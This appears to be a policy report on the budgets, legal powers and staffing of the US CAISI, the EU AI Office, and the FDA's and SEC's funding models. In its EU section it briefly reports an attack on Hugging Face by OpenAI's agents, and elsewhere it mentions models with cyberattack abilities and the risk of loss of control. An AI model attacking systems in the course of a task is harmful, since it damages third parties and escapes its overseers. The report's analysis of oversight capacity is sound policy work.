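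The administration's request for 2027 is $27 million in one NIST document and $28 million in another. NIST's submission to Congress adds $16 million to a base of $11 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST directors, gives an increase of $17 million. The extra million is almost certainly an adjustment for inflation, because NIST's AI programme as a whole was due to receive $947,000 for inflation and $16,053,000 for CAISI's expansion, which add up to exactly $17 million. NIST did not explain why the base was $11 million instead of $10 million. It had budgeted $56 million for AI in 2026, $1 million more than Congress's minimum, and may have given the difference to CAISI.

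Salaries and benefits for the new staff would have taken about $5.1 million of the $16 million in the first year, when NIST expected some posts to be empty for part of the time. NIST planned to spend the rest on research contracts, equipment and other running costs. It sought this growth while the administration proposed cutting funding for its laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, with large cuts to quantum science and biotechnology.

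The $20 million comes from the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would authorise the spending, which sets how much Congress may later grant, but CAISI could not spend the money until Congress also passed an appropriation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed.

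Transformer gave a different account of the amendment, citing two unnamed sources who said that a procedural rule had stopped attempts to add more money. Under the rule, a bill could not exceed a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, then $20 million. Roll Call's version is safer to rely on because it reported on the session itself, but the ceiling would help explain why Obernolte gave up an amendment that had support from both parties. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, favoured a higher sum but did not want it to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the amendment.

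Obernolte withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. This change might have mattered as much to recruitment. He again said he did not know the right number.

Congress had not set CAISI's budget for 2027 by the start of December. It had passed none of its regular appropriations bills by 1 October and was funding the government until 11 December through a temporary law called a continuing resolution, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) and its report on the Space Force budget. Such laws mostly hold spending at the previous year's level, so CAISI probably still had about $10 million a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee had published a draft spending bill for the Commerce Department and other agencies, but in mid-November its chair had not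 said whether the committee would meet to debate its bills.

That draft included $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. This is about 40 times CAISI's appropriation. Export controls were the strongest power the government used against an AI company in 2026.

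### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, a well-regarded researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and held the post for four days. The White House had him removed after realising he had worked for the company, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, an American site on government technology. Transformer also attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. A regulator has good reason to worry about a director's ties to a firm he will oversee, but the same concern would apply to someone from OpenAI or Google, and the usual remedies are selling shares and staying out of certain decisions.

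Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. He was in charge when CAISI announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section about the agreements from its website without explanation.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA, the electronic intelligence agency, could decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI. That month the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations.

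Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted the need for secrecy about some threats and welcomed the NSA's expertise. But he argued that outside researchers build on published evaluations, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, since a detailed account of what a model can break into might help a criminal choose one, but that is a much weaker reason for publishing nothing.

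The halt also contradicted the administration's own budget request. NIST had asked Congress for $5 million for research and "the publishing of evaluations of frontier models". Its target was eight published reports in 2027, or four if Congress refused the increase.

CAISI also had little part in the Commerce Department's decision that year to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, which the company then took offline. CAISI is in the same department and, according to Transformer, seems to have tested the model concerned only days earlier. Fall received a briefing on what the model could do and held technical meetings with Anthropic. But the decision came out of a struggle between people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Bessent and Wiles later pressed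 the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also had only a marginal role in the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

As further evidence of CAISI's weakness, Transformer pointed out that when OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety testing of these models, they listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. This suggests that CAISI found less, but it may have reported findings privately or in classified form, and companies choose whom to credit.

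Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST director Arvind Raman became acting director of CAISI while keeping his own job. AP reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, although Budd had asked in June. In November, CAISI still had no permanent director and wasn't publishing reports.

### Money, legal authority and political protection

Almost everyone involved says CAISI needs more money. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that testing experts were hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in companies. He wanted CAISI to attract talented people for tours of duty, which he said "does require resources", FedScoop reported. OpenAI also asked for more money and support for CAISI. Twenty-six organisations, including companies, universities and campaign groups,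 had urged Congress in April to increase NIST's AI funding, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

Their case is good as far as testing goes. Ten million dollars has to pay for staff, computing and contracts, and a few dozen people cannot test every important model thoroughly while also writing standards and helping other agencies. With 34 more posts, CAISI could probably examine more models and spend longer on each. It might also be able to pay better, although a larger budget does not by itself raise the salary for a pay band.

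But money explains little of what went wrong in 2026. CAISI had enough to complete more than 40 evaluations and to employ people whom other officials respected. A bigger budget would not have saved Burns's job, reversed the order on publishing, or made Bessent and Wiles consult the test results. Kratsios's involvement shows that funding and permission to publish were separate questions. He was one of the two officials Budd asked in June to let CAISI publish, and in July he supported more money for it.

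A different explanation is that CAISI has no legal power, so neither companies nor other agencies have to act on its findings. The June executive order did not change this. It provides for companies to offer models to the government for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, but states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

Britain's AISI complicates this explanation, because it has no such powers either and still appears to have more influence. Transformer attributed that partly to AISI's links with other parts of government, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and to Jade Leung's second job as the prime minister's adviser. AISI also has much more money, so the comparison cannot show which advantage matters most. The episode with Anthropic's models is clearer, because the government used a strong legal power over the company and CAISI's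 evidence still counted for little. Officials needed a reason to consult CAISI before they acted, and a power to compel companies would not have given them one.

Congress could also give new powers to an agency other than the center. In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require government reviews of the most powerful models before their release. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but developers would have to give the models to the NSA, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out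 the NSA's recommendations.

Under this bill, however, the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. An agency with too few evaluators to finish in time would lose its power over the model, so Congress could not rely on legal authority to make up for a lack of staff.

The events of 2026 most strongly support protecting CAISI from political intervention. The White House removed one director, and the administration stopped the reports and took down the page about the agreements. None of this required a vote in Congress, partly because no law sets out CAISI's duties. Obernolte's bill would write them into law, which Transformer argued would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to abolish and more attractive to job applicants. The bill would also order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and become a separate office in the Commerce Department. According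 to Transformer's unnamed sources, some members of the science committee have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, Defense or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety.

A statute that only establishes CAISI would protect its existence more than its independence. A president could still replace the director or keep CAISI's reports secret unless the law also limited the grounds for dismissing the director and required CAISI to publish specified results. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drafted a broader bill that would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST and have it license private auditors of AI models. That plan stalled because the draft would also have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept.

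Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, noted that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another bill she had written with Obernolte, and might go ahead without him. Her new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. More than two dozen House members from both parties also formed a group to work on AI bills and respond quickly to incidents. Bills not passed before the new Congress meets will lapse, so supporters of Obernolte's bill may have to start again, and Trump could veto whatever they pass.

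### The plan to move CAISI's leaders

On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials answer to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' summary in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Information did not name the three officials, and it cited two unnamed sources, a White House official and a senior Commerce Department official.

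AP's report of 8 November described a looser arrangement, in which people at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This account came from two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISI. Both reports describe CAISI's leaders moving closer to the president's staff, but neither establishes how many had moved by December or who could overrule them.

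The administration's main argument for the move is coordination. The White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department had shown why CAISI's leaders should be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. The dispute over Anthropic supports this, because CAISI tested a model in one part of the government while the president's advisers argued about it in another. A tester who works alongside those advisers has a better chance of correcting a technical mistake before it becomes policy. Some people told AP that the move might also bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

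Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the AI industry, or for other political reasons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told AP that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would serve the public. An evaluator's findings are useful to people outside government only if they believe it would report them unchanged even if they embarrassed the president or a favoured company. That is harder to believe when the evaluator answers to a presidential adviser, and harder still when CAISI publishes nothing for other researchers to check.

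An AI testing body can work closely with political leaders and still publish, as AISI did while Leung advised the prime minister. CAISI seems to have moved closer to political leaders and stopped publishing at about the same time. According to the Commerce Department official, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI around April, about six months before the October report. If they accepted at once, they were already involved when the publishing stopped in June and when CAISI's tests counted for so little in the dispute over Anthropic. The administration could answer that an informal role was too weak and that a direct line of command would work better. That answer would be more convincing if the administration let CAISI publish again.

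## The EU AI Office and the staff needed to enforce a law

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack, but only about 40 people work in its unit overseeing the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, take a model off the European market and fine its developer.

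The European Commission set up the Office in 2024 within DG CONNECT, its department for digital policy, and under that department's annual management plan (European Commission, 2024). The Office is therefore not a separate agency. Its staff work under the Commission's pay and hiring rules. The Commission formally decides on fines, and its leaders also have to deal with the American government about trade.

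### What the law allows

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce them. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, matched each of the new powers to an article of the Act:

- Article 91: demand documents and information
- Article 92: evaluate a model, and get access to it if necessary
- Article 93: order corrective measures
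- Article 101: impose fines

Corrective measures can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million.

Every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model may pose systemic risk, the developer must also deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and loss of human control. Most large developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that gives them an agreed way to show compliance. Meta has not signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), though the law still applies to it.

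The Act is weaker before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the Act generally exempts testing at that stage, which left it unclear whether the Act covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. But Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before publishing anything, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The officials' account is probably more reliable, because they were describing their own dealings with the companies, but they also said the briefings were voluntary.

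The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, gave the Office more work and more powers. It put the Office in charge of AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office can also inspect premises and interview staff, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

### From an information request to a fine

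The Office first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. It almost certainly sent them on 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and the Commission had already confirmed the requests by 26 August. In an interview published that day, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests had been sent that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported a Commission spokesman's confirmation the same day.

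The AI Office sent some of its requests for information to developers of the most advanced models, asking about safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Office had left out some developers because it had been in close contact with them for months. To make such choices, officials need to know which companies have important models and which have been evasive.

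The Office's lawyers then have to state the legal basis and purpose of each request, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. Someone with technical knowledge has to write the questions. The Office wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It's harder for a company to be vague about which employees can copy the model's files, and how quickly it would notice if one of them did, than to answer "Is your model secure?" with general reassurance.

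The Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that if a company does not reply, the Commission can issue a further request and then fine the company for ignoring that one, but Mondaq warns that ignoring any request could bring a fine. Either way, the Office needs case handlers to track deadlines and lawyers to judge whether a claimed trade secret is real. A company also risks a fine for an incorrect or misleading answer, but only if somebody notices the problem.

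A company's answer to the Office may run to hundreds of pages of test results, security procedures and risk assessments. The staff who read it have to know what a good test looks like, since a reassuring result may only mean that the company did not try hard to draw out the model's abilities. Experience inside a developer helps, and Simon Möller, who leads the Office's AI safety work, came from Google. If the documents are inadequate, the Office can begin what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in which it asks about internal testing and safeguards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024).

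When documents and discussions with a company do not settle a question about its model, the AI Office can test the model itself. A warning from the Office's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also lead to an evaluation. Engineers who can build these tests and run them on secure computers are the scarcest staff. The company's experts will look for mistakes in the method, so the engineers also have to keep records good enough for a court, which an academic evaluator may never have had to do.

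If tests show that a model will help a novice break into a hospital's network, the Commission might order the developer to add monitoring, restrict who can use the model, or withdraw it. Engineers have to judge whether a proposed fix would work. Economists can estimate what a withdrawal would cost businesses that have built products on the model, and lawyers have to show that no milder measure would be enough.

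To fine a company, the Commission must establish that it broke the rules intentionally or through negligence, and set an amount that reflects the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, so the Commission needs litigators who understand the technical evidence. It must also be willing to withstand political pressure. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google in July under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported.

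Public reports up to early December describe questions to companies but no evaluation, corrective order or fine under these powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The work so far has therefore drawn mainly on the Office's lawyers and on people who can read technical documents, and has not tested whether the Office has enough evaluators for a contested case.

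### How many people do the work

The Commission announced in May 2024 that the Office would employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). It planned to move 60 from elsewhere in the Commission and hire the other 80 by the end of 2025. But the Office had more than 125 staff in September 2025 and reached 140 only in 2026, about two years after it opened. Virkkunen gave the figure of 140 in a written reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* still gave "more than 125" after May 2026, which explains why the lower number keeps appearing.

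In July 2026 a Commission official gave Soares a more detailed count of 145 staff in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The other 73 mostly work on research, innovation and the use of AI in areas such as health, so half of the Office's staff have little to do with enforcing the rules on models.

The figure of 36 in many headlines is the headcount of the AI safety unit, known inside the Commission as A3. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) used it a few days before the powers took effect. *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article from tportal based on Politico's reporting, gave 37, and Virkkunen's reply to Müller gave "over 40". These differences are small for a unit whose staff keeps changing, and the counts may also differ in whether they include trainees or seconded staff.

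The safety unit's 38 staff are easily confused with 38 new posts that the Office may get in addition. AP reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the Office "with an additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies", and Financial Express wrote that it had already added them. But according to Soares, the Commission had only proposed the posts, and they depended on the EU's budget for 2027. If the EU funds them all and the Office fills them, it will have 183 staff, though it has not said how many would go to the safety unit.

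The staffing figures do not come with an official count of the developers covered by the Act, but more than 30 received requests in August, and Virkkunen said the requests did not go to every developer. With 30 companies, the Office would have 2.4 people per company in its two enforcement teams and 1.3 in the safety unit.

That comparison is a little unfair to the safety unit, which concentrates on models with systemic risk, because far fewer companies make those. If there were ten such companies, the unit would have almost four people for each. Four people could read a company's documents and stay in contact with its safety team, but they would struggle to also test each new model and prepare a court case. Some of the 38 must also be managers, lawyers or assistants. Virkkunen's reply said that a majority of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. AISI has far more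 technical staff and does not have to defend fines in court.

### Why hiring is slow

EU rules fix a salary for each grade and step, so managers have little room to improve an offer to a particular engineer, and the Office has no equivalent of AISI's technical allowance. Its job postings in 2025 listed salaries between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay little tax, so they keep more of this than they would of the same salary in most European countries. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but were not competitive for people with expertise in AI.

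The contracts on offer also make recruitment difficult. Permanent EU officials have some of the most secure jobs in Europe, but the usual way to get one is through a long general competition that was not designed to find machine learning specialists. The Commission can hire specialists faster as temporary or contract staff, but these jobs normally end after a fixed number of years. A researcher who moves to Brussels for one of them earns less than a company would pay and does not get the job security that usually makes up for it. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, told Politico that the Commission needed to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay.

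Staff must also be citizens of an EU country, which excludes British, American, Indian and Chinese researchers however well qualified they are. The Commission tries to balance its staff among the EU's 27 member states. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any strict rule required this in the AI Office and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. This can still delay an appointment if a manager has to explain why three of the last five recruits came from the same country. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that few Europeans have the right expertise and that many of them prefer the United States, or European cities with more AI companies than Brussels.

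The selection procedure takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

Senior posts took longest to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole Office, managed it herself. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience. He had worked on telecoms policy and roaming charges but not on AI safety. He knows how to get a decision through the Commission, which an outside researcher would have had to learn, but he relies on others for technical judgement. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. About 19 months later, the Commission announced in its press release *Commission starts enforcing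 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that it had chosen Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on the safety and verification of AI systems.

The Office has still attracted some good people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The safety unit's first employee, Jan Brauner, was a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from AISI. Keeping them is harder, and at least two staff left for AISI in 2025. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and had left by July 2026. In a unit of 38, losing one experienced evaluator can leave nobody who knows a particular kind of test.

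### The demand for 160 staff

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to increase enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech article. AI Founders did not explain how the figure of 160 was reached and reported no reply from the Commission. This target covers only enforcement staff and is separate from the total of about 160 that the whole Office hoped to reach by the end of 2025.

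Other estimates are similar. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 people in total. They had 72 in July 2026. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reported that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 people. None of these estimates is backed by a published calculation of how many models the Office should test each year or how long each test takes, so they are best read as informed judgements. A safety unit of 160 people would have about five for each of 30 companies, or 16 for each of ten, enough to give every leading developer its own team.

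Money alone would not get the unit to 160 people by 2030. It grew from nothing to 38 in about two years, or 19 a year, and would now have to add about 31 a year while also replacing everyone who left. Pal already considers the pool of candidates very small.

Müller asked the Commission whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Replying for the Commission, Virkkunen defended the present arrangement by pointing to the unit's technical staff, support from ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), and companies' obligation to comply with requests, which would start in August. That obligation gives the EU an advantage over AISI, which relies on voluntary access.

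A small team can also do a lot if it chooses its cases carefully. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its staff on the few companies with the most capable models. She thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. A well-chosen fine may change the behaviour of companies that the Office never investigates, because they fear they could be next. The Office can also rely on others to report problems through its complaint form, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and another for businesses that build products on somebody else's model.

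The AI Office can also hire outside firms to do testing. The European Commission invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including a contract for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. An outside firm can pay market salaries and employ people of any nationality, which avoids the two worst obstacles to hiring. But officials still have to specify the tests, check the results and defend them in court. The firms best able to do the work may also want contracts from the companies they would be testing.

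Choosing few targets can also leave other risks unwatched. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned the Commission not to spend all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, the risks that had made headlines that year. Touzet likewise named biological risks among those that should get attention before there is a visible warning. A team of 38 can follow one or two of these subjects in depth. If it picks cybersecurity because the incidents of 2026 involved hacking, it may have nobody free to notice a model that gives dangerous advice about biological viruses.

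## How the FDA and the SEC got money and pay above the ordinary limits

Economists and political scientists explained small oversight budgets long before AI. The benefits of oversight are spread over everyone, while the costs fall on a few organised companies. Voters do not notice a harm that never happens, legislatures grant money one year at a time, and some legislators would rather have a weak regulator. Two American agencies nevertheless obtained money or pay above the ordinary limits. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, began charging drug companies fees to fund its reviewers after 1992. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, won permission in 2002 to pay its staff more than the general federal scale allows.

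### Why oversight budgets are often small

Mancur Olson, an American economist, argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A company that expects a rule to cost it $100 million will hire lobbyists, while a citizen whose risk of harm the rule would slightly reduce probably won't write a letter. George Stigler went further and argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation that serves them, for example by keeping competitors out.

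This fits AI only in part. TechUK and OpenAI both asked for more money for testing bodies that have no legal power over companies, which suggests companies fear a regulator's powers more than its budget. If AI companies had to wait for a regulator to finish its review before selling their products, as drug companies do, they might even want its budget to grow.

The evidence that voters overlook prevented harm is stronger. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared spending on natural disasters with votes in American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation beforehand, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. AISI's extra £120 million likewise came after months of AI security incidents.

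Annual budgeting explains agencies' sense of insecurity better than it explains their low budgets, since Congress can raise a budget each year as easily as cut it. But an agency can shrink even if nobody votes for a cut. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described how this happened in *Food And Drug Administration* (2002). Between 1994 and 2001, the FDA had to find about $250 million for compulsory federal pay rises that Congress had not funded, which it did partly by reducing staff in areas such as food and medical devices.

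The claim that legislators prefer weak regulators is the hardest to test. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that an agency's opponents help design it and use the opportunity to build in obstacles. But a low budget looks much the same whether legislators are hostile, indifferent or short of money. For example, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that left CAISI with a limit the bill's author called insufficient.

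Other economists think regulators get too much money. William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials want bigger budgets and know better than legislators what their work costs, so agencies tend to grow too large. Sam Peltzman concluded in a 1973 study that the stricter American drug law of 1962 had reduced the flow of new medicines and cost patients more than it saved them. On this view, giving a regulator more money may only lead to more delay.

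Determining whether a particular agency is underfunded requires evidence of work it should have done but did late or not at all. Neither theory can provide that evidence, but both the FDA and the SEC had it.

### Company fees for faster drug reviews

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained more about how long it took than about the drugs it rejected. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), companies would pay user fees, which fund their own regulation, and in return the FDA would hire more reviewers and decide faster.

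*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes how the bargain works through a deadline for each review, counted from when a company submits its application. The FDA promised to meet the deadline in nine reviews out of ten. It had six months for a "priority" drug, one that could be a significant advance on existing treatments, and 12 months, later cut to ten, for a standard drug. The FDA works out these goals with industry, patient groups and others, and the health secretary sends them to Congress in a letter.

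No law requires the FDA to meet the deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA still has a reason to meet them, because its authority to collect the fees lasts only five years at a time. If it missed its goals too often, Congress and the companies might not renew the arrangement, and the FDA would lose the money that pays its reviewers. The current authority expires on 30 September 2027, according to BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies.

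Congress also tried to keep fees from replacing public money by requiring that they add to what the FDA already spent on drug reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. The FDA may collect and spend fees only if it also spends a minimum amount from its appropriation. For fiscal 2025 the minimum was $287.6 million and the FDA spent $399.0 million, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. Congress must still specify the fee amount in its yearly spending laws, so the FDA's use of fees still depends partly on the annual budget.

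The FDA used the money to expand its drug review staff from the equivalent of 1,277 full-time employees in 1992 to 2,346 in 2000, an increase of 84%. By 2025 it had 5,153. Fees covered 7% of the cost of drug reviews in 1993, about half in 2001 and 77% in 2025, when they paid for $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion total.

GAO found that between 1993 and 2001 the median approval time fell from 27 months to 14 for standard drugs and from 21 months to six for priority drugs. BIO credits the programme with largely ending the "drug lag", the delay before medicines already on sale abroad reached American patients.

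Researchers disagree about how much of this to credit to the fees. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003) reported on a study by researchers at Michigan and Harvard that found no effect on approval times. Their article in *Health Affairs* gave more weight to the number of reviewers than to who paid for them. If that is right, an ordinary appropriation of the same size would have worked as well, and the fees mattered because Congress had not offered one. But *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argued that little evidence showed the FDA's budget had caused the earlier delays. It also described a rival explanation, that the fees changed what officials were rewarded for.

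The improvement was also smaller than it seemed. The FDA could meet a deadline without making a final decision by telling the company, in an "approvable" letter, that it would approve the drug once certain problems were solved. The company then had to resubmit and wait through another review cycle. The share of successful standard applications approved in the first cycle fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001. A government that promises to evaluate AI models within a fixed time could likewise meet its target by returning incomplete verdicts.

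The FDA could spend the fees only on drug reviews, and it also had to spend a minimum amount from its appropriation on these reviews. Officials could not calculate the exact minimum until the year ended, so they usually spent more to avoid falling short, which left less for the agency's other work. Staff for that work fell from 7,736 to 6,571 while the number of drug reviewers rose. The FDA inspected fewer makers of medical devices and stopped routinely inspecting those whose products carried lower risks.

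When Congress renewed the programme in 1997, it shortened the deadlines and added duties, such as arranging meetings with companies within fixed periods. FDA officials told GAO that the workload had raised turnover and left reviewers without time for training. Most of the scientific occupations involved had higher turnover than comparable jobs in other federal health agencies.

Fees also did not lift the legal limits on reviewers' pay. Congress did that separately for some scientists in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which let the FDA offer them salaries far above the usual cap. Posts can still stay empty when the FDA has the money for them. Part of the fee formula pays for extra reviewers when applications increase, but by the end of fiscal 2025 the FDA's main drug centre had filled only one of the four posts created this way.

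### Approvals just before the deadline

Officials who hurry to meet a deadline may approve drugs they would have questioned with more time. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved close to the deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA said it could not reproduce their figures, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

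Carpenter admitted that he had missed four or five safety warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. His corrected results covered drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15% later received a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the corrections narrowed the gap from 11 percentage points to 10.

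The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues first used data on 1,034 drugs approved since 1950 to show that deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. After the six-month deadline took effect, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the deadline existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the cluster of approvals moved with it. That shift is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

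They then compared what happened after approval to drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline and to all the others, 337 drugs in total. Those approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The comparison adjusted for the disease, how new the drug was, whether it had priority and how experienced the company was.

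In *Time Enough for Safety*, the economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this second result, arguing that the study left out obvious alternative causes and that its data contained clear errors. When they corrected the data and added the missing factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a stake in the answer but also good access to the records.

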